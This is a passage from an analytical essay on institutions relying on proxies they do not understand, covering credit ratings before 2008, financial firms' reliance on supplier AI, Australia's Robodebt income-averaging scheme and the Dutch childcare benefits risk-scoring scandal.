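Some of the people closest to the securities lost their own money, which greed alone does not explain. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the personal home purchases of managers who worked in securitisation. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold their houses or at least put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also kept tens of billions of dollars of the supposedly safest CDO slices. According to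 HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P said after the Senate report that it, "like many others", had not foreseen how fast and how far housing would fall. S&P had an obvious interest in saying so, but the home purchases suggest that many people in the industry had not foreseen it either.

Some analysts understood how losses on subprime mortgages depended on house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi, Andreas Lehnert and two colleagues, reproduces a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. If house prices rose at a moderate rate, they expected a subprime pool to lose 5.6% of its value. If prices fell by 5% a year for three years, they expected a loss of 17.1%. They called this case a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5%. They were wrong about how likely prices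 were to fall, but even what they did understand evidently didn't guide the people who decided what Lehman bought. The bank went on buying property assets until it held more than four times its own capital in them, and it went bankrupt in September 2008.

Incentives probably explain most of why so few people checked the ratings, and why those who found problems let them pass, but relying on ratings was still harmful. An agency could sell a generous grade only because buyers and regulators would accept it without doing their own analysis. If more buyers had been able to tell a sound AAA rating from a bad one, agencies would have earned less by inflating grades.

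The case is much weaker evidence of the kind of skill erosion seen in AccComp's accountants. CDOs of subprime slices were new, and most of their buyers had never known how to analyse them, so they had no skill to lose. The rating let these buyers enter a market they would otherwise have had to learn about or avoid.

### Taking the ratings out of the rules

The Financial Stability Board, through which the regulators, central banks and finance ministries of the large economies coordinate, responded in October 2010 with its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA [credit rating agency] Ratings*. It asked governments to remove ratings from laws and regulations wherever possible, or to replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. It also asked banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of relying "mechanistically" on a grade. It expected large institutions to do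 more of this than small ones, and it still allowed firms to use ratings as one source among several. The board was also concerned that one downgrade can set off a wave of sales when a rule forces every holder to sell a bond as soon as it loses its grade.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, gave every federal agency a year to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings. Each agency then had to remove those references and substitute a standard it considered appropriate. But the law did little about the conflict of interest in having issuers pay for their ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

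The rules that replaced credit ratings show how hard it is to require understanding by law. For ordinary bonds, bank supervisors told banks to establish for themselves that the borrower could meet its commitments over the life of the investment. For slices of loan pools, the 2013 capital rules replaced one calculation with another. The new formula uses the capital that the underlying loans would require, the share of loans in serious arrears and the position of the slice to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. It is short enough to check by hand, and nobody pays its author for a favourable result, but it is still a proxy for knowing what is in the pool.

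The same rules also require a bank to be able to show its supervisor that it has a comprehensive understanding of the features that could affect the slice's performance. If it can't, the slice gets a risk weight of 1,250%. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that comes to 100% of the slice's value, so the bank must fund all of it with shareholders' money. Before the crisis, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for a $100 slice graded AAA, even if it had never examined the slice. Now it can need $100 for a slice it doesn't understand. Whether this works depends on how closely supervisors question the banks, because it is easier for a bank to produce a thick file than to understand the slice.

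From 2009, American insurance regulators hired outside firms, first the asset manager PIMCO and later BlackRock, to model losses on mortgage securities, and used the results to set insurers' capital requirements. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the change lowered the requirements, and that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. Insurers were responding to the capital rules, much as investors had before the crisis. The regulators had become more careful about whose model they used, but insurers didn't have to model the losses themselves.

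There is little evidence that institutions rebuilt their own analysis. The Financial Stability Board reviewed progress in 2014 and found it uneven, with more success in removing ratings from regulations than in developing alternatives. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner studied the written investment rules of American bond funds and found no decline in the use of ratings after the crisis, although no law required the funds to keep them. A fund's investors need a simple limit on what the manager may buy. A letter grade is easy to write into a contract and easy to check, and no one has yet offered a measure good enough to replace it.

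### What financial firms know about their AI

Many financial firms now depend on outside suppliers for AI, as investors once depended on agencies for credit ratings. The Bank of England published the latest survey of how these firms use AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, with the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those they considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier.

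凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% a complete one. The two results do not show that understanding declined, because the newer question was about suppliers' systems and different firms answered. techUK, a trade association, said the 2024 survey showed that firms relying on suppliers had the most trouble understanding their AI, so one would expect a lower figure for those systems alone.

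Firms rated their own understanding without having to demonstrate it, so the 24% is more likely to be too high than too low. A firm may have called its knowledge deep because its staff had read the supplier's manual. In the full survey, 94% of firms had written policies on AI, but only around half reported that they monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. A mistaken summary of a contract does less damage than a mistaken purchase of $40 billion in securities, if the summary's reader can recognise the mistake.

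The larger resemblance to 2008 is that many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In the copula, a shared supplier is part of M, the common factor. The errors of a hundred banks using different models would partly cancel out, but if the banks all use the same model, a faulty update can affect them all on the same day, as 凤凰网 points out. Each bank's own record of reliability would have given it little warning.

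The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators address this sort of problem in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks should test a model's design before using it, compare its output with real outcomes, and watch for market changes that could make it less accurate. They should also consider whether several models rest on the same assumptions or data, the question CDO buyers most needed to ask. If a bank uses a supplier's model, it should develop its own understanding of the model's design and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

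The guidance centres on "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by people with enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. Lehman's analysts had the expertise. So did the analysts at Moody's and S&P who saw lending standards slip, but their firms would have lost business by acting on what they saw.

However, the supervisors have said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but by then the harm may already have happened. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks should decide for themselves what controls such systems need. According to KPMG (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks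 use them.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank supervisor can reasonably worry less about simple arithmetic than about a model of the housing market. But simple arithmetic can do great harm if an institution applies it to hundreds of thousands of people without asking whether it is the right calculation, as the Australian government did when it automated the recovery of welfare debts.

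## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money for welfare benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, divided a person's annual pay by the 26 fortnights in a year and used this average in place of what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

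### How an average replaced an inquiry

Australian benefits depend on what recipients earn each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, which compares the reports with the annual pay figures that employers give the tax office. If the annual figure is higher, the person may have under-reported, or may have worked for part of the year and legally claimed benefits for the rest.

Before the scheme, officers looked into such mismatches. They seldom used averages, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. This account comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). From July 2015, Human Services wrote to recipients and left them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't supply their fortnightly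 pay, Human Services used the average.

This reversed the usual burden of proof by making recipients show that they did not owe money, instead of making the government show that they did. The scheme covered benefits from as far back as 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might have had to find payslips more than five years old. In a pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond, far more than the department had assumed in its budget. Someone who never saw the letter because they had moved house could end up with the same averaged debt as someone who had no answer to it.

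An online version of the scheme started in July 2016. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that it produced 20,000 new debts a week, as many as staff had calculated by hand in a year. That must have been a peak, because the scheme produced a total of 794,000 debts.

### A false debt of A$5,200

A hypothetical worker earns A$1,800 a fortnight for half the tax year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the other half. While on benefits she earns nothing and truthfully reports A$0 every fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$23,400 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Spread over 26 fortnights, her pay averages A$900 a fortnight.

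Suppose that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$100 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$1,800 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$900 | A$900 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Cut calculated from the average | No benefit claimed | 0.5 × (A$900 − A$100) = A$400 |

The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,720.

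Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Another recipient is on benefits all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight without reporting it. Her benefit should have been A$50 lower in each of those 13 fortnights, so she owes A$650. But her income averages A$100 a fortnight, which is just low enough for the system to find no debt.

The average is reliable when pay is steady, but for many people on benefits it isn't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He adds that students are especially unlikely to have steady pay over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year. According to Carney, the government's own data already contradicted the assumption that earnings were stable.

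### The legal advice

Officials in Human Services' compliance branch, who were under pressure to recover more money, proposed the scheme in June 2014. The officials, who were not lawyers, wrote that the law was no barrier, but the section of the Social Security Act they cited allows averaging only in particular circumstances.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that a debt calculated by "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time. But in January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan conflicted with the law.

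Human Services also had a warning from its own analysis in 2014, which showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. The figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have led the department to check.

Instead, officials at Human Services removed words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a brief that mentioned a need for new legislation but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission concluded that this was likely to mislead ministers who didn't know the proposal's history, and that Morrison had let it happen by not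 asking an obvious question.

### Frontline staff and the tribunal

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, realised that the new process didn't collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The same day, Campbell emailed all staff, denying that the department had changed how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that other public servants told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service.

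Taylor had the understanding that AccComp's accountants had lost, but she had no power to change the process.

The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called this a 20% error rate. The true error rate could have been much higher, because any false debt produced by averaging also counted towards the 80%.

People who disputed their debts could eventually appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. The tribunal set aside several averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average was not sufficient evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. Its national manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct, but at the time she had not sought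 legal advice on what the ruling meant for everyone else's debts.

Carney sat on the tribunal and ruled against the department, so he is not a neutral observer. He argues that the government avoided appealing so that the public wouldn't learn of the rulings. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients with the same kind of debt had no easy way to find out that the department had lost.

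Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which would be roughly 400 of the 794,000. Human Services hadn't labelled these cases, so to count them for the Royal Commission, officials had to search the files for people who seemed to have earned the same amount every fortnight for months. Such steady pay was rare among recipients, so it was a good sign of an averaged debt, and anyone at the department could have run the same check years earlier.

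### The Ombudsman's investigation

In early 2017, after weeks of public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government agencies, began to investigate. His office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Social Services sent only a legal opinion it had just obtained, which supported averaging as a "last resort", and left out an earlier opinion that contradicted it.

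The Ombudsman's office learned from Human Services that the original plan had needed new legislation, and asked Social Services again. This time Social Services supplied both opinions and said that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission found this claim plainly false.

The Ombudsman's report came out in April 2017 with a letter from the head of Social Services, who vouched for the scheme's legality. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter considerable weight. Both departments then cited the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful, though this independent check had in effect repeated the department's own assurance.

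The Ombudsman had enough material to be suspicious, including two conflicting legal opinions, and he had legal powers to demand information and documents. But Human Services' chief lawyer knew that the department held other legal advice that he had requested, and she took no steps to make sure he received it. The Royal Commission later recommended giving the Ombudsman a further power to obtain information and legally requiring departments to help with the office's investigations.

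### The Amato case and its consequences

Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Human Services had calculated the debt by averaging and claimed about A$2,750 plus a penalty, and the government had taken her tax refund towards it. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt from her actual fortnightly pay and found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48.

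The government conceded the case, and on 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders declaring the debt unlawful because the department had no evidence that could support its conclusion. That month the government announced that it would no longer claim debts based on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

Carney puts the final count at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion for the government to repay or write off. SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the government had wrongly taken A$721 million from around 400,000 people. Some people accused of owing debts died by suicide, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two whose families named the scheme as a factor. Such deaths did not lead the department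 to review the method, though it may have reviewed the individual cases.

The first class-action settlement, for A$112 million, did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and lawyers reopened it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This included A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests, which could otherwise have reduced the benefits of claimants still on welfare. Parliament passed a bill on the exemption in September 2026.

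The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision in 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

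### Lost understanding or ignored knowledge?

Government lawyers identified Robodebt's central mistake in 2014, two years before the online system existed, so that system cannot have eroded the skill needed to see it. Taylor understood the problem from inside the process, and tribunal members understood it from the files of individual recipients. All of them had less power over the scheme than the people who wanted it to continue. Most of the evidence does not support the explanation that officials trusted a computer and forgot how to check it.

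Those people had strong reasons to continue. The government had promised welfare savings, and the Royal Commission described officials as acutely aware of how much they mattered to ministers. It also found that officials had withheld bad news from their superiors. In that respect the department resembled the credit rating agencies before 2008.

Some of the people who ran the scheme did not understand it. The officials who proposed it misread the law. Their colleagues kept defending income averaging as a long-standing practice. Officers had used it for years, but usually with other evidence that the person's pay was regular. The practice had been acceptable only because of that evidence, and Human Services lost sight of this, a loss of what Rohde calls institutional memory.

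In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging and learned that the department had never obtained any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on his request. Her successor, Renée Leon, asked the department's chief lawyer more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and was told that it was. The Royal Commission thought it reasonable for a new head to rely on that answer. Leon was not told of the legal problems that others in government had known about for over three years.

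Officials showed a good deal of what the social theorist Robert van Krieken, whom Carney cites, calls "wilful ignorance", which falls between honest ignorance and deliberate deceit. A briefing on the pilot's results never went to the head of the department. The consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly finished a critical report in 2017, and the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided the department should not receive it. The Commission also found that Wilson had avoided asking too closely how Human Services could carry out its plan without averaging. Training would do little for an institution like this, because its senior staff had reason not to want to know.

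The role of automation is also less obvious than the name Robodebt suggests. Staff were applying averages by hand on a large scale from July 2015, a year before the online system. In early 2017 the minister responded to public criticism by requiring a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. This did little to help because staff had to follow the same rule, and the department went on claiming unlawful debts until late 2019.

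IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, which called the initial removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Automation made the mistake much bigger. At the old pace of 20,000 manual calculations a year, the department would have needed about 40 years to produce 794,000 debts, and there would have been far fewer to cancel when the tribunal ruled in March 2017. The online system also removed the conversation in which a recipient might have told an officer that she had been out of work for half the year.

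Human Services may have lost investigative skills later. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many short-term and agency staff to deal with enquiries. Many of them would have known averaging only as the normal way to calculate a debt. Nobody tested whether they could have investigated a case the old way, so the loss of skill remains a guess.

### What has changed in law

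The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automated decisions. First, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People affected by a decision should have a clear way to get it reviewed, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness.

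Publishing the business rules would probably have helped a great deal. Whiteford or any welfare lawyer could have seen from one line of the rules that the department was treating an average as proof of fortnightly income. An auditor who inspected the system itself would have had less reason to rely on a letter from the head of Social Services.

In 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Attorney-General's Department later consulted the public on a legal framework. But in April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that nothing had changed on this point and that the government was introducing new automated tools that people had little power to override. One of these tools, for aged-care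 funding, falls short of both recommendations.

A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under an amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone, or does something closely related to making them. Carney points out that they don't have to disclose how the program works. Robodebt's recipients would have learned little from such a notice that they hadn't already worked out from their letters. Federal agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI, though compliance has been patchy. The government rejected the Royal Commission's separate call to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so it could still keep the details of a similar scheme from the public.

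The reforms to appeals are more substantial. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can refer a problem that affects many people to ministers, department heads or a revived Administrative Review Council. Agencies then have three months to report to the council on what they have done. The tribunal used this power in December 2024, after a ruling that Social Services had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The council decided not to hold an inquiry, but the department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts, a step that had required a court case under Robodebt.

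These powers depend on somebody appealing first. If one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, a system that makes 1,000 wrong decisions has about a 61% chance of producing no appeals, assuming people appeal independently. A later system of automated welfare penalties ran for years without complying with the law before the responsible department paused parts of it, and the tribunal had not detected the problem.

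Carney also asks how well the reforms would work if a machine-learning system replaced Robodebt's simple arithmetic. Amato's lawyers could show what was wrong with her debt by comparing her averaged income with her payslips. When the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to select childcare benefit claims for checking, parents had a harder task because neither they nor the officials handling their files could see why the score was high.

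## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores without reasons

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

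Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The state pays it in advance and calculates the entitlement later, so an honest mistake can leave a family owing money. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, had focused more on fraud since 2011. Pressure to tackle fraud grew when a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Amnesty reports that the tax authority also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to make large claims, justified or not.

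### How the model chose files

Staff built the model from past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked. The model gave a weight to each feature that was more common among the incorrect applications. Every month, before payments went out, it scored the pending applications from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff were supposed to check everything above 0.8, then the next highest scores as time allowed. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, adds that the office did not select applications in which nothing had changed, however high they scored.

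The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. A small personal contribution to the childcare costs often raised the score substantially. Poor families usually pay a small contribution because the state covers most of their costs, so this indicator probably raised many of their scores.

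Another indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office had added it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from non-citizens. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated and concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister.

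In 2017 the tax authority told the investigators that it did not use nationality to select applicants for checks. Two years later the director of the benefits office acknowledged that earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete. By then the office had dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. A second indicator measured how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number. According to the model's documentation, this was meant to show how long someone had been in the country, but the ministry did not point out the link with nationality until 2022.

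### What the reviewer saw

The tax authority said in a written statement, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. According to the letter from Ministerie van Financiën, reviewers didn't know the risk score either. They knew only that a file had come to them for checking.

There were exceptions. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that a screening team added the scores to its assessments of suspected abuse, and could share them with fraud investigators and with the teams that reviewed files by hand. Four months earlier, the ministry had told parliament that the benefits office's fraud investigations did not use the model, so it evidently had not known who was receiving its scores.

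The reviewer checked the application against the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents. A new applicant could wait several months for any money, while a parent already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. If the parent didn't send the documents, or the office failed to record them properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit.

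The benefits agency tested whether reviewers treated these files more harshly than others because a computer had marked them as suspicious. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that the office had picked because the benefit was large.

| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
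|---|---|---|
| Files | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewer asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parent did not reply fully | 221 | 197 |
| Reviewer sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

On this measure, reviewers treated files the model had selected slightly better, though in both groups most parents who didn't reply in full got no reminder. Reviewers marked the model-selected applicants for special handling more often, but this seldom led to another check. The agency studied its own conduct, with two outside professors validating the work, and it looked only at procedure, not at whether reviewers had reached the right answer.

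### One family's debt

In 2014 the tax office asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent the details, but the office kept asking for more documents without saying which ones it wanted, as Eychenne recounts in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. The office then stopped the benefit and demanded €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years.

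It isn't clear whether the model selected the Jansens. Parents couldn't find out at the time, and the benefits agency has since said that it cannot reconstruct whether the model was right to select particular people. But the Jansens' experience fits what the official documents describe. A reviewer who doesn't know what is supposed to be wrong with a file can't tell the parents what they need to prove. Reviewers could have told parents about a fault they had found, such as a missing signature, but Amnesty International reports that the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions.

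### Why a flag without a reason is hard to check

Suppose the model selects a file because the nursery is 60 kilometres from the family's home. If the reviewer knows this, she can call the mother, learn that she works next door to the nursery, and close the file. She can also tell the people who maintain the model that long distances often have an innocent explanation.

Without the reason for a flag, the official reviewing the application has to check everything. If she finds a missing signature, she can't tell whether she has found the problem or overlooked a worse one. If she finds nothing, she doesn't know whether the flag was a mistake or she should keep looking.

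Her results won't show how good the model is either. Suppose it selects 100 files, and 30 contain a serious error, such as a claim for hours of childcare that nobody used. Half of the other 70 have only a minor fault, such as a missing signature or an unanswered letter. A reviewer who applies the rules strictly will cut or stop the benefit in 65 cases. The real reviewers did so in 60% to 70% of the files that the model selected. The model could have been good at finding serious errors, or most of the files it flagged could have had none and the reviewers often found a minor fault instead.

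The benefits office then used the reviewers' decisions as new training examples. In the invented case, the model would receive 65 examples of incorrect applications, more than half of them with only trivial errors, and would learn to flag similar applications. The office also trained its model on some randomly selected applications. These would have made the examples more representative, but reviewers presumably judged them by the same strict standard.

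Dutch benefits reviewers who never saw the risk score could not defer to it, which is an argument for hiding it. The Swedish mammography trial also hid the software's marks until radiologists had finished their own reading, so that they would look at the whole image first. But the radiologists could then compare the marks with their own findings, whereas the benefits reviewers never learned what the score was based on.

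### The all-or-nothing rule

Many people who have studied the scandal think the model did much less harm than the repayment rule. A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The state pays 90%, or €10,800, and the family pays only €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. A proportional rule would entitle the family to 90% of the €11,800 the nursery received, or €10,620, so it would have to repay €180. Officials read the law as meaning that a family that had not paid its full share was entitled to nothing, so they would demand all €10,800, which is 60 times as much.

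The rule hit poor families hardest because they had received the most. A rich family with the same costs and the same €200 shortfall would have received and had to repay €4,000. Amnesty International also reports that the office assumed intent or gross negligence if parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000. It did not allow these parents to repay in instalments.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reduce a benefit in proportion to the shortfall. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. As in the Robodebt affair, someone inside the institution understood the problem but had no power to correct it.

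The dates support this explanation. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, who received a demand for more than €100,000. The demand arrived in 2012, a year before the model existed. Many other victims came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childcare provider and pursued all its clients.

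The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model selected over 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefit, but only about 5,500 of them are recognised victims. So the model selected at most about one in seven of the victims, and some of those would have got into trouble even if the model had not selected them.

This count leaves out anyone whose score only strengthened an existing suspicion. There may be few such people, since the consultancy PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores with other investigators had not directly led to benefit cuts. The model also influenced who faced the harsh rule. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, the benefits office found a disproportionate number of single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000. Some of this is expected because poor families receive the largest benefits,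 but the ministry could not rule out bias.

Families therefore lost most of the money because of the rule, and the model helps explain which families lost it. Under a proportional rule, the invented family would have had to deal with some paperwork after a bad flag and would have lost perhaps €180.

Two parliamentary inquiries examined much more than the software. The first inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second's, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published in 2024 by the parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed. It also criticised the model because it lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias.

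### Would reasons have been enough?

Reasons for the scores would have helped reviewers dismiss some bad flags and ask parents for the right documents. But a list of indicators is often a poor explanation. According to the ministry's analysis, the highest scores came from a combination of features, and most people with those scores would have stayed in the riskiest group if one feature had been different. A reviewer who learned that an applicant was single, poor and not Dutch would know why the model had selected her, but would have no evidence of an error in her application.

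The people who did know about the indicators didn't fix them. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of citizenship as an indicator. After the benefits office explained it, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the childcare model for another five years. The office regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but did not properly examine what kinds of people it selected until late 2019.

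Even a reviewer who understood a file perfectly would have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. If she saw that a family had made an innocent €200 mistake, she would still have had to demand €10,800. Reasons could have protected that family only if she had the authority to act on them.

### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By mid-2026 the government had completed nearly all the individual assessments and was working on claims for further damages, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

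The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. Four in five victims choose to have their damages assessed by SGH, a foundation that listens to their whole story. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the target. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the minister responsible for speeding up the process. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October with clearer steps and deadlines.

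The state may also owe more to victims' children. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raise the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions.

The compensation scheme has made large errors in parents' favour. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that is at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. If NRC's sources are right, the state still had trouble telling valid claims from invalid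 ones, even with people assessing each file. Their figure would also make the earlier estimate of one in seven much less certain.

### What Dutch agencies have changed

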